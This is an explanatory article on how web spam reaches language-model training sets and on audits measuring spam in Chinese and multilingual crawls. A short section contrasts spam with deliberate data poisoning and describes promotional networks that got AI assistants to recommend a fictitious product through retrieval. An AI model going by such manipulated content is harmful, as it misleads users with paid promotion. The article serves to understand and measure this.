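# Web spam in training data and its effects on language models

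## What is web spam, and how does it reach a training set?

Web spam is text or links that people put on the web to win search ranking or clicks rather than to inform readers. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large amount of text, most of it from a web crawl, which is a collection of pages that a program downloads automatically by following links. Any large crawl includes spam. Much of that spam is older than any chatbot, and the people who wrote it were usually trying to fool a search engine.

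*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005), the established classification, defines spamming as any deliberate action "meant to trigger an unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance" for a page, given its true value. Relevance is how well the words on a page match a query. Importance is how popular the page is on the web at large, which a search engine infers mostly from links. This definition covers anything done to raise a page's rank without making the page better. Many people who optimize sites for a living would reserve the word "spam" for pages that turn up in answer to unrelated queries.

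### Why people make it

Visitors from a search engine are worth money. An affiliate site earns a commission when a reader follows its link to a shop and buys something, so its owner has a reason to publish thousands of "best dehumidifier" pages even if nobody has tested one. Sellers of illegal gambling and pornography have a stronger reason, because they cannot easily buy ordinary advertising. Mainland China and Indonesia both prohibit most gambling, and search results are one way betting sites can still reach people there.

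The share of spam that promotes each of these things varies between studies. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiled the findings of eight earlier studies. In the Klingon study of 2017, sex accounted for 46% of 478,879 underground-market keywords and gambling for 39%. Du and colleagues (2016) examined 930 sites that were customers of spammers and found that 22% were for sales and services, 20% for gambling and 17% for surrogacy. The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies count different things, but gambling is near the top in most of them.

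### Stuffed keywords and link farms

Keyword stuffing inflates a page's relevance score by repeating search terms. In the basic textbook scheme, a search engine multiplies two numbers for each word in the query: the word's share of all the words on the page, and its rarity across the whole collection. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use the word "apple" as an example. If it appears 6 times on a 30-word page, its share is 0.2. If 4 of 40 documents contain it, its rarity is 10, and the page scores 2. A spammer has no real control over rarity but can increase the word's share. Adding "apple" another 30 times makes it 36 of the page's 60 words, which triples the score to 6.

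Plain repetition is easy to detect, so spammers also copy genuine news articles and scatter their own terms through them, or join sentences from unrelated pages. They use software to do this in bulk. Under Google's spam policies, generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings is "scaled content abuse", whether it is done with generative AI, by scraping other sites or by automatically swapping in synonyms.

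A link farm is a group of sites that exist mainly to link to one another or to a customer's site, so that search engines treat it as more important and rank it higher. The classic target is PageRank, Google's original method, which gives a page a high score if pages with high scores link to it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe an arrangement that maximizes the score of the page the spammer wants to promote. Every other page in the farm links to that page, and it links back to all of them, so that crawlers can find them and no score is lost at pages without outgoing links. No page in the farm links to outside sites, because that would give some of the score away. The spammer then adds as many links as possible from other people's sites, for example by posting comments on blogs.

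Spammers can buy an expired domain instead of building a site's reputation themselves. When an owner lets a web address lapse, other sites still link to it, so the buyer inherits the reputation those links confer. One of Google's examples is casino content on a domain formerly used by an elementary school. Google announced rules against expired-domain abuse and scaled content abuse in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), and said both practices had grown in popularity.

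### Spam on other people's sites

Injected spam is promotional text that someone other than the owner places on a page, often after breaking into the site. It lets spammers use the site's existing reputation instead of slowly building their own. Netcraft's *How Fraudsters Are Poisoning Search Results to Promote Phishing Sites* describes a marketplace where buyers choose the keywords and links to insert into hacked sites. Prices often start at $1 per listing, and addresses with a strong reputation, such as those ending in .gov, can cost more.

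In *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble* (2016), Liao, Yuan and colleagues made one of the first large measurements of injected spam. They searched university, government and similar domains for words far in meaning from what such sites normally publish, such as "Viagra" or "casino". To exclude innocent matches, such as a medical article about Viagra, they checked whether the same sales vocabulary recurred across many of a site's pages but was rare in the rest of its content. Starting from 30 search terms, they examined 100,000 site names and flagged about 11,000 as infected, with a false detection rate of 1.5%. The infected sites included about 3% of .gov domains and 3% of .edu domains, Stanford and MIT among them. A single gambling campaign had reached 188 Chinese universities and 510 Chinese government agencies. About 80% of cases were break-ins, and the rest exploited pages that let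 visitors post text unchecked.

Spammers also target commercial sites. In *Scalable Detection of Promotional Website Defacements in Black Hat SEO Campaigns*, Yang, Wang and colleagues monitored more than 7,000 commercial Chinese websites for five months and found injected promotion on 11% of them. Their detector concentrates on page titles and descriptive tags in the code, which influence ranking but are hardly noticed by visitors.

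Attackers often hide spam text so that a site's owner won't notice and delete it. Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda (2025), in *Just Dork and Crawl*, monitored Indonesian sites for a month in mid-2025 and confirmed gambling spam on 346 pages across 147 websites. Two thirds of the pages belonged to academic or government domains. On about half the pages, the attackers had used a formatting instruction that stops a browser from displaying the text, and on another 23% they had positioned text far outside the visible screen. Attackers also still used keyword stuffing, and one page on a university's site contained the word "slot" 715 times. Cleanups often did not last, and gambling text returned to 150 of the pages after they had been clean for a while.

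Some injected spam requires no break-in. Some websites respond to a search that finds nothing with a page that repeats the query. A spammer can type an advertisement containing a gambling site's address into a university's search box and get back a page on the university's domain with the advertisement in its title. Links on link farms and blogs then lead crawlers to that page. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this technique in *Into the Dark*. In data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, they counted 3.2 million URLs of such pages on 10,209 websites. About 77% advertised adult content.

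### From crawl to training set

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public and regularly updated web archive. No crawler can fetch the entire web, so its operators must choose where it goes next, and links are an obvious guide. *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) describes a map of links among 385 million hosts (roughly, site names). Common Crawl used this map to rank hosts and decide where to expand the crawl. A link farm built to raise a site's Google ranking could therefore also attract Common Crawl's crawler.

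The attraction seems to have been limited, at least at that time. In a post updated in February 2018, Common Crawl estimated that clusters of link spam made up possibly half or more of the hosts on its map. Yet the 300,000 domains it had identified as spam supplied less than 2% of the pages in its October crawl. A count of spam domains does not cover injected spam, which appears on domains that belong to others, such as a university or a shop.

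The crawler saves each page as HTML, the code a browser uses to draw it, and another program then extracts the plain text by stripping out the tags and scripts. This step can turn hidden spam into ordinary text. The instruction that hides a passage from visitors affects only how the page is drawn, so a program that removes tags without drawing the page can output the hidden words along with the visible ones.

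Developers then remove some of the text. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual steps for web-scale collections as source selection, language identification, quality filtering, safety or blocklist filtering, and removal of duplicates. A quality filter is a rule or a trained classifier that selects which pages to keep, and a blocklist excludes pages by address or forbidden words. Removing duplicates works well against a farm that publishes one page a thousand times, but less well against spam whose wording varies.

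The text that remains after filtering is split into tokens, the units a model handles, and then used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. For a large model, this process repeats across trillions of tokens. Unless developers have given some sources less weight than others, each token in a betting slogan that passed the filters counts as much as a token in an encyclopedia.

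### How a repeated phrase becomes one token

A token may be a single character, part of a word or a whole phrase. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "indivisible", which OpenAI's tokenizer splits into "indiv" and "isible". Developers usually build the list of tokens by running an algorithm called byte-pair encoding over a large sample of text. The algorithm starts with the smallest units, counts every pair of neighbors, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

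A toy collection contains sixteen short Chinese texts. Six consist of 大发快三 (*dafa kuaisan*), the name of an online lottery game, four of 大家 ("everyone"), three of 发现 ("discover") and three of 快乐 ("happy"). Ties go to the leftmost pair.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 大 + 发 | 6 | 大发 |
| 2 | 大发 + 快 | 6 | 大发快 |
| 3 | 大发快 + 三 | 6 | 大发快三 |
| 4 | 大 + 家 | 4 | 大家 |

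After three merges, the lottery game's name is a single token, and it enters the vocabulary before the word for "everyone". The by-products 大发 and 大发快 also stay in the vocabulary. Real tokenizers start from bytes, with three bytes per Chinese character, so they need more merges, but they choose them the same way. Merges depend only on frequency, which keyword stuffing raises. In a collection of billions of pages, one stuffed page is not enough, because the phrase has to be common across the whole sample.

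Chinese is particularly exposed to this. Tokenizers generally split text into words, typically at spaces, before they start merging characters into tokens, and no merge can cross a split. An English slogan of four words therefore tends to remain at least four tokens. Chinese has no spaces between words, so an entire slogan can become a single token.

### A news page in mC4

The lottery game in the table comes from a Chinese news page in mC4, a multilingual training set that Google researchers built from Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues selected the page and split it into tokens using the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The copy dates from 18 October 2019. Most of the page is normal, but gambling text fills the very beginning and end, and 大发快三, a single token in that vocabulary, appears 67 times.

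Zhang and colleagues do not identify who put the gambling text there, but it looks like injected spam. Sucuri's *Chinese Gambling Spam Targets World Cup Keywords* describes a campaign that the security firm has tracked since 2018. The attackers change the titles of hacked sites to Chinese gambling text. The new title appears in search results and in the page's code, while visitors with an ordinary browser see the original. The campaign matches the text in subject and period, and most of the affected sites were Chinese. This resemblance does not prove that the news site was hacked, and its owner could equally have sold the space.

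A filter that keeps or drops whole pages must either keep this page's 67 mentions of a lottery game or lose a usable article. A score averaged over the whole text may well favor keeping the page, since most of the words come from the article. Filtering by domain has the same problem on a larger scale. A blocklist of gambling sites would not normally include a news site, and blocking every domain with some injected spam would remove Stanford and many government agencies. Comparing whole documents for duplicates does not help much either if the same advertisement surrounds a different article on each hacked site.

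To keep the article and remove the advertising, a filter has to work on smaller pieces, such as lines or paragraphs, or at least detect that one phrase recurs dozens of times on a page. This single page shows that text of this kind got into a widely used training set, but not how common the pattern is.

### Accident and poisoning

Whoever wrote the gambling text on that page was almost certainly trying to improve a site's search ranking, and the text entered mC4 by accident. In October 2019 the release of ChatGPT was three years away, and a lottery site had nothing to gain from influencing a language model.

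Poisoning means placing text in training data on purpose to change how a model behaves. Spam and poison may arrive by the same route and may look alike, but they differ in the writer's aim. A spammer wants volume and popular search terms and is indifferent to what a model learns from them, while a poisoner chooses words for their effect on the model and would rather go unnoticed. So even a great deal of spam in a training set is not evidence of an attack, and an experiment with carefully designed poison does not measure the harm that ordinary spam does.

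Generative engine optimization is a newer business that publishes promotional articles so that AI assistants will recommend a client. Tang and colleagues mapped one such network in China, with 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. Nearly all of the articles promoted ordinary goods and services, and few promoted the gambling and pornography typical of search spam. In March 2026 Chinese state television demonstrated a service of this kind that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. China's internet regulator afterwards described malicious marketing by this method as a form of AI data poisoning, whereas Google's policies treat attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search engine as spam.

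These articles target AI systems, but the effect that Tang and colleagues measured comes through retrieval. When a user asks a question, the assistant searches the web and bases its answer on the pages it finds, without changing the underlying model. By the definition above, the articles are spam with a new target. They would be poisoning if the vendor wrote them to get them into training data. They may end up there anyway, since the next crawl can collect them like any other page.

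## How much of the Chinese web crawl is spam?

A web crawl is too large to check by hand, so an audit published by Zhang and colleagues in August 2026 estimates the amount of spam from samples. In their 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, 79.52% of the Chinese tokens they counted stood for spam phrases, mostly ones that advertise pornography, up from 35.35% in 2021. They counted only tokens of at least three Chinese characters, and most Chinese words are shorter than that, so the share of all Chinese text that is spam is probably lower.

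### From a sample to a ratio

Zhang and colleagues read documents in order from the start of a collection until they have a large enough sample. They then run byte-pair encoding on the sample, which often merges recurring strings into single tokens, and count how often each token occurs. Common spam phrases therefore turn up even if they aren't on a list of forbidden words.

Next, a language model sorts the tokens into six categories: normal content, adult content, online gambling, online gaming, online video, and "anomalous", which covers strange or out-of-place phrases. Tokens in the last five categories are called polluted, and the pollution ratio is their share of all the counted tokens.

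Sorting is the hard part because many spam phrases look innocent. 菲律宾 means "Philippines" and 申博 can mean "apply for a PhD", but 菲律宾申博 is an online gambling brand. The model therefore receives each phrase with its search results. It is a version of GLM-4-32B, an open Chinese model, that the group fine-tuned on tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary that human annotators had labeled for the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues. When annotators were unsure about a phrase, their instructions were to check whether at least three of the first five search results were pornography or gambling.

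The model picked the right category for 97.32% of the labeled tokens it had not seen in training. This is less impressive given that always answering "normal" would have been right about 77% of the time. Still, the result held up in other setups. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point with other search engines and regions, and was 95.64% with a different base model, Qwen-2.5-72B.

The group also tested whether labeling mistakes could distort the totals. They changed 2.68% of the labels, the model's error rate, and recalculated each year's ratio. The largest change was 1.55 percentage points. The published changes are consistent with reassigning each changed label at random to one of the other five categories. This test would not reveal the possibly larger shift in the totals if the model consistently mislabeled a whole family of common phrases.

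Zhang and colleagues checked their sampling by comparing samples with the full text. A 0.25% sample recovered 76.83% of the tokens, and the category shares had a relative error of 4.25%, which would turn a true share of 40% into roughly 38% or 42%. Sampling also made the audit about 148 times as fast. For the yearly snapshots, they used 1% samples of about 10 GB of text each, with an expected relative error below 3%.

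The samples probably resemble the crawls they came from, even though they were read from the start of each collection. This method could bias a sample if similar pages are stored together, but in a test on Common Crawl it had almost the same error as random selection (2.57% against 2.65%). The crawls themselves may not resemble the Chinese web.

### Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot roughly once a month. Zhang and colleagues chose one per year, aiming for February, and used the plain text that Common Crawl extracts, before any quality filtering. They estimate that Chinese makes up 5.19% of a snapshot, or about a terabyte of uncompressed text.

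| Snapshot | All polluted tokens (%) | Adult (%) | Gambling (%) | Gaming (%) | Video (%) | Anomalous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.35 | 24.73 | 5.31 | 0.40 | 3.93 | 0.98 |
| 2022 | 61.87 | 54.53 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 4.75 | 1.38 |
| 2023 | 62.90 | 55.86 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 4.89 | 1.37 |
| 2024 | 34.83 | 28.01 | 1.48 | 0.33 | 3.86 | 1.16 |
| 2025 | 38.01 | 30.53 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 5.05 | 1.47 |
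| 2026 | 79.52 | 68.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 8.39 | 2.12 |

The ratio nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, fell to its 2021 level in 2024, and doubled again between 2025 and 2026, so it has not risen steadily. Adult content accounts for almost all of these changes.

The last jump looks smaller in percentages than in the ratio of polluted to normal tokens. That ratio rose sixfold, from about 0.6 in 2025 to almost four in 2026.

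Gambling's share fell from 5.31% to 0.21%, partly because the growth in adult content reduced every other share. But gambling also declined relative to normal content, from about eight tokens per hundred normal tokens in 2021 to about one in 2026.

### Eleven open training sets

Developers rarely train on the raw crawl, so Zhang and colleagues also audited the Chinese text in 11 open training sets. Some are broad multilingual collections, such as *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), and others are Chinese collections, such as *ChineseWebText* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2023).

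| Training set | All polluted tokens (%) | Adult (%) | Gambling (%) | Anomalous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38 | 76.10 | 0.56 | 1.53 |
| mC4 | 25.41 | 0.31 | 23.17 | 1.15 |
| HPLT | 4.95 | 1.95 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| CulturaX | 3.36 | 0.15 | 2.45 | 0.42 |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| ROOTS | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| WanJuan | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| MAP-CC | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
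| SkyPile | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| CCI3 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| WuDao | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

OSCAR's creators intended it as raw material, and its spam ratio is higher than that of any of the six raw snapshots. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. The spam in mC4 is almost entirely gambling content, while OSCAR's is almost entirely adult content. CulturaX combines text from both and has a spam ratio of only 3.36% after cleaning.

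The five sets with the lowest ratios, all below 1%, emphasize Chinese sources that their developers selected or filtered more heavily. WanJuan, for example, includes books, patents and exam questions as well as web pages, so filtering alone does not explain its low ratio.

Differences among these five sets probably mean little, since some of what the model labeled as polluted in the cleaner sets is obviously not spam. Zhang and colleagues' examples include "UN Web TV", which the model filed under online video, and "sexual characteristics", which it filed under adult content. In SkyPile, it also labeled 性和准确性 as adult, which the audit translates as "sex and accuracy". The character 性 can mean "sex", but it is also a common suffix, like "-ity" in English, so the string is more likely the end of an ordinary phrase such as "reliability and accuracy".

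False alarms can make up at most 0.50% of the count in WuDao, because that is its entire pollution ratio. Unless the model is much worse at judging raw web text, such mistakes can't explain ratios of 30% or 80% elsewhere.

### Why mC4 has two very different ratios

The audit's figure of 25.41% for mC4 is about ten times what the same group reported a year earlier. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues put the polluted share of mC4's Chinese text at 2.14% by direct count and 3.13% by a method that estimates how common each token is from its position in a vocabulary. The audit does not discuss the discrepancy.

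The likeliest explanation is the denominator. The formula in the 2025 study divides by all Chinese tokens and gives each token a weight proportional to its length. The audit divides only by tokens of three or more characters. An invented text of 1,000 tokens illustrates how much this matters:

| Kind of token | Number | Characters in each | Total characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short words | 950 | 2 | 1,900 |
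| Ordinary long phrases | 38 | 4 | 152 |
| Spam phrases | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2,100 |

The audit's rule discards the 950 short words, leaving 50 long tokens. Twelve of those are spam, so the pollution ratio is 24%. For the same text, the 2025 formula keeps everything and counts characters, so the ratio is 48 spam characters out of 2,100, or about 2.3%.

The denominator alone would explain the gap in the real mC4 only if long tokens made up roughly 8% of its Chinese text, which is plausible because most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters. Differences between the samples may also contribute, since the audit covered a 71 GB portion of mC4 and the 2025 study trained its tokenizer on a random subset.

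The yearly figures need the same caution, and the 2026 ratio of 79.52% does not mean that four fifths of Chinese text in Common Crawl is spam. If ordinary text in the crawl had the same mix of short and long tokens as the invented example, that ratio would correspond to only about 22% of all characters, and a ratio of 38.01% to about 4%. These conversions are too low because they treat every short word as ordinary, and spam also uses short words, such as 毛片 ("porn film").

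Comparing years is further complicated because Zhang and colleagues train a new tokenizer on each sample, and a tokenizer can hold only a limited number of tokens. When spam is plentiful, spam phrases take up more of the vocabulary, so some ordinary long phrases may be split into shorter tokens and drop out of the count. This would exaggerate the rise in spam in a bad year. The audit does not measure how large the effect is.

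### What the labels include

The group's definition of a polluted token is also broader than spam. It covers anything "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" by the standards of mainstream Chinese, including "watch online", the title of a television series, and *Honor of Kings*, a popular mobile game. Any of these could appear in a newspaper. The model labels a phrase based on web search results for it, so the phrase gets the same label in an advertisement as in an article about advertisements.

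Spam can also be mistaken for normal text. "Chinese subtitles" counts as normal, though it would fit just as well on a page of pirated or pornographic videos.

If the definition covered only the adult and gambling categories, the ratio would be 30.04% in 2021 and 68.93% in 2026. The other three categories add between 5 and 11 percentage points, depending on the year, so the broad definition does not explain the high level or the jumps.

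### Counts by page and by volume

Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues at Google (2023) built *MADLAD-400*, a multilingual training set, from every Common Crawl snapshot available in August 2022. They noticed that the Chinese part had a particular problem with pornography, so they listed strings that signaled it and deleted every page that contained one. This removed 17% of the Chinese pages but 56% of the file size.

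Pornography made up about a sixth of that collection's pages but more than half of its bytes, so the deleted pages were, on average, about six times as large as the ones that stayed. The share by bytes is closer to the proportion in a model's training text, because longer pages contribute more text.

Both figures are imperfect measures of spam. Kudugunta and colleagues had already applied other filters, and their list did not target gambling, so their figure may be too low. But a single matching string was enough to flag a page, so the 17% may include ordinary pages with a few injected words.

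Chen and colleagues got a much smaller number. They processed nine snapshots from 2021 to 2023 and removed pages that averaged more than one sensitive word for every two lines. Their list covered sex and gambling, but also violence, drugs and religion. This step removed 7.36% of the text left after earlier filtering.

Several features of their procedure lower that number. Earlier steps had discarded about half the text, largely because the dataset was meant for simplified characters and much of the crawl was in traditional ones. They had also discarded pages made up of very short lines, a format that suits lists of links. A word list also catches only the words on it, and a reader unfamiliar with these sites would see nothing to ban in "domestic premium content", one of the most persistent adult phrases in the audit. The 7.36% is therefore best read as a minimum for the text that was left.

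Oepen and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers to judge random documents from HPLT 3.0, a cleaned dataset. For Chinese, the 95% confidence interval was 0–3% of documents for pornography and 2–8% for "unnatural" text, which includes lists of search keywords but also boilerplate and obvious machine translation. The audit's figures for this set, 1.95% adult content and 4.95% pollution overall, are consistent with the readers' judgments, though the units differ.

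But people can disagree widely about which texts are "unnatural". One of two people who read the Czech sample applied the label to 34% of texts, and the other to 1%. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell et al., 2025) reported 25% unnatural text and no pornography in the previous release of the Chinese data. The drop from 25% to the new range might be due to better processing or to a different reader.

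Estimates of adult content agree better in the cleanest sets. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) merged several existing Chinese collections, including WanJuan, MAP-CC, SkyPile and WuDao. After further filtering, a classifier labeled 3.16 GB out of 3.8 TB (about 0.08%) as toxic, meaning offensive or adult. In the audit, adult content makes up between 0.04% and 0.10% of the counted tokens in those four sets. The two measurements use different units and definitions, so the close match is partly luck, but both suggest a share of around one part in a thousand.

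None of these groups had people label a large random sample of the raw crawl, where such a check would be most useful.

### Why the ratio jumps

Sampling and labeling errors of the size the audit measured are far too small to produce swings of 25 to 40 percentage points, so the snapshots do differ. The Chinese web may have changed, or the crawler may have visited different parts of it.

Zhang and colleagues say the fall in gambling content is consistent with tougher enforcement against cross-border gambling aimed at Chinese users. This explanation is reasonable, but they do not test it, and the decline was uneven. Most of it came between the 2021 and 2022 snapshots, and the share rose in 2024 before falling further. They do not explain the much larger swings in adult content.

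One snapshot may be a poor guide to a whole year, because the crawl can vary a lot over a few months. Chen and colleagues' sensitive-word filter removed 11.35% of the text in a snapshot from late 2021, then 7.58% and 4.53% in the next two. It removed 15.95% in early 2023, then 5.12% and 3.48% in the following two snapshots. The early 2023 figure is suspect because the preceding filter removed only about 20% of that snapshot's text instead of the usual half, so the snapshot may have been processed differently. Even without it, the share removed more than halved between late 2021 and May 2022.

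The two measures also changed by different amounts between 2022 and 2023. Common Crawl had no February snapshot in 2022. According to Common Crawl, one crawl ran from 16 to 29 January and the next began in mid-May, so the audit's 2022 figure probably comes from the January crawl. Its 2023 figure probably comes from the crawl that ran from 26 January to 9 February. Chen and colleagues filtered both crawls and removed twice as large a share of the second as of the first, while the audit's ratio rose only from 61.87% to 62.90%.

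Changes in how the crawler finds pages could also matter. Since October 2024, Common Crawl has been adding addresses in languages other than English to the list its crawler starts from, which might have affected the 2025 and 2026 snapshots. But the list had grown by only a little over 4,700 addresses when Common Crawl described the project, while a snapshot contains billions of pages. The project also began too late to explain the rise in 2022 or the fall in 2024.

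Link farms are a more plausible explanation. If the crawler follows links into a few enormous networks of pornographic sites one year and misses them the next, the ratio could change widely even if the rest of the web changes little. The audit has no breakdown by site, so this is a guess. It would be fairly easy to check, because the method takes little enough computation to run on every snapshot in a year and the crawl records the address of each page.

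### How quickly the vocabulary changes

Zhang and colleagues also compared the tokens themselves from one year to the next, using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens that appear in both years divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they share no tokens. The table gives the average for neighboring years, first for the most frequent tokens in each category and then for all of them.

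| Category | Top 10 tokens | Top 100 tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal content | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Online video | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Adult content | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Anomalous | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Online gambling | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.48 means that about 65% of one year's tokens are also on the next year's list, and an overlap of 0.15 means that about 26% are.

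Gambling vocabulary changes fastest because much of it is brand names. "Lecheng Sports" and "Sun City" appeared and then disappeared, while generic terms such as "casino" and "lottery results" persisted. Adult spam has a more stable core of stock phrases, such as "domestic premium content", that recur year after year. Spammers attach new words to them, as in "peach uncensored domestic premium". Zhang and colleagues suggest that adult and gambling sites keep coming back under new names after the authorities block them. The overlap figures are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

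The decline in gambling phrases could explain part of their turnover. If fewer gambling phrases are common enough to become tokens, the second year's list is shorter, and the overlap falls even if every phrase on it was also on the first year's list. Comparing only the top 100 tokens avoids most of this problem, and gambling still has the lowest overlap.

At this rate, a keyword filter that listed every gambling token in one snapshot would contain only about a quarter of the gambling tokens in the next year's snapshot. A short list of the most common adult phrases would stay useful longer, since roughly 60% of the top 100 carry over from one year to the next.

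## How much spam is there in other languages?

Fluent speakers read samples of cleaned web text in 23 languages and, in most of the languages, found pornography in less than 2% of documents. Unnatural text, a label that includes word lists written for search engines, was more common and varied far more between languages. Estimates for uncleaned text are rare outside Chinese, and most of them count only sexual words, so they are of little use for judging how much gambling or affiliate spam the raw crawl contains.

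### Readers' judgments of cleaned text

Oepen and colleagues checked these 23 of the nearly 200 languages in HPLT 3.0. Speakers read between 50 and 1,000 random documents per language, 348 on average. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for about half the languages, including those at the extremes.

| Language | Pornography (%) | Unnatural text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian (Bokmål) | 2–7 | 2–7 |
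| Finnish | 2–4 | 7–11 |
| Serbian | 0–6 | 6–27 |
| French | 0–4 | 10–21 |
| Chinese | 0–3 | 2–8 |
| Japanese | 0–2 | 13–23 |
| English | 0–2 | 0–5 |
| Persian | 0–1 | 8–15 |
| Russian | 0–1 | 2–5 |
| Czech | 0–1 | 24–30 |
| Catalan | 0–1 | 0–1 |

Of the 23 languages, only Norwegian and Finnish have intervals for pornography that start above zero. Czech has the highest share of unnatural text, but its two readers disagreed so sharply that the figure mostly reflects how one of them understood the label. Japanese and French have the next highest shares.

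*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* describes a similar check of 22 languages in the previous release. Readers saw up to 1,000 characters from each of 200 documents per language (600 for Russian). Pornography made up 0–2% of the sample in every language except Turkish, where it made up 6%, or about 12 documents. The 95% interval for the Turkish figure is roughly 3% to 10%, so Turkish probably did have more than most. The later audit did not include Turkish.

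Unnatural text ranged from 0% in Bengali to 28% (22–35%) in Asturian, a minority language of northern Spain. It was 2% in German and Hindi and 25% (18–31%) in both Chinese and Persian. Only part of the unnatural text was spam. Readers reported lists of goods and services and ungrammatical advertisements, but also leftover Wikipedia markup and pages that were mostly menus.

The share of unnatural text in some languages changed a lot between the two audits. It fell from 18% to 2–5% in Russian and from 14% to 0–1% in Catalan, but rose from 2% to 5–13% in German and from 9% to 24–30% in Czech. Better cleaning would not explain the increases, so some of the change probably comes from differences in how the readers judged the text.

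In the earlier audit, Burchell and colleagues also compared older and newer crawls. A quarter of each sample came from Common Crawl pages of 2017–2020, and these were about half as likely to be unnatural as older Common Crawl pages or pages from the Internet Archive, another large web archive. They suggest that the link rankings Common Crawl adopted in 2017 helped its crawler avoid spam. Pornography rates did not differ consistently between the groups, but they were too low for samples of this size to show much.

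### Earlier audits of single lines

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found far more pornography in some small languages. Its 51 volunteers judged 205 samples, usually of 100 lines each, from five multilingual datasets, and concentrated on the languages with the least text. The table gives the average share of pornographic lines, first with every language counted equally and then with languages weighted by size.

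| Dataset | Languages equal (%) | Weighted by size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 5.30 | 2.86 |
| ParaCrawl | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| OSCAR | 0.48 | 1.63 |
| mC4 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| WikiMatrix | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CCAligned matches English sentences with their supposed translations on other pages of the same site. In 11 languages, more than 10% of the sampled pairs were pornographic, including 24% for Oromo, spoken mainly in Ethiopia, and 18% for Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal. But hardly any of the "Wolof" pornography can have been real pairs of English and Wolof sentences, because in 98% of the Wolof sample at least one side was in the wrong language or was not language at all.

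In OSCAR, the problem was worse in large languages. Pornography accounted for 5 of 100 lines in French, 4 in Dutch and 3 in Spanish, but only 1 each in English and Chinese. With 100 lines per language, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In the later HPLT audits, readers judged passages from whole documents instead of single lines, which makes it easier to recognize a page of search keywords, and they could label text as unnatural. Kreutzer and colleagues' scheme had no category for text in the right language that reads unnaturally, as they noted, so a line of keyword spam could count as correct. The lower rates of pornography in HPLT do not show that the web became cleaner, because HPLT's developers had filtered the text and the two projects mostly covered different languages.

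### Sexual terms in English and adult tags

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) searched English pages for terms collected from adult websites, before any quality filtering. They took 1% of the files in Common Crawl's late-2020 snapshot, which left 5.8 million pages after selection by language. At least one term appeared on 2.36% of the pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%.

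A page with a single match could easily be a health article, so the share of pornographic pages is probably closer to 0.73%. Luccioni and Viviano also ranked the pages by how much they resembled a high-quality source such as Wikipedia and split them into thirds. About 90% of the pages with ten or more terms were in the bottom third. Luccioni and Viviano did not look for gambling, fake pharmacies or affiliate pages, so the total share of spam could be well above even 2.36%.

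*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, gives a more recent figure. The model's developers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and removed pages with banned words in their addresses, which excluded about 1% of the pool. The pool had not yet been filtered for English, so it included other languages. Checking addresses misses injected spam, so the 1% is not an estimate of all spam.

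OSCAR's 2022 release has tags for adult documents in dozens of languages. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, list how much text has the tag, and for ten languages they also give the total size. Dividing one by the other gives these rates:

| Language | Adult-tagged text | Tagged MB per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.6 GB | 81 |
| Portuguese | 104 MB | 61 |
| Dutch | 61 MB | 54 |
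| Japanese | 124 MB | 48 |
| French | 156 MB | 41 |
| Italian | 81 MB | 35 |
| Russian | 314 MB | 29 |
| Spanish | 61 MB | 16 |
| German | 77 MB | 16 |
| Chinese | 74 MB | 8 |

Even in English, less than a tenth of a percent of documents are tagged as adult, and the tags almost certainly miss most adult text. In one English file of 119,325 documents, only 28 had the tag, while a model that Jansen and colleagues had trained on tagged documents flagged 1,215, including all 28. The model is also unreliable, since it missed 27 of the 31 tagged documents in a file it had not been trained on.

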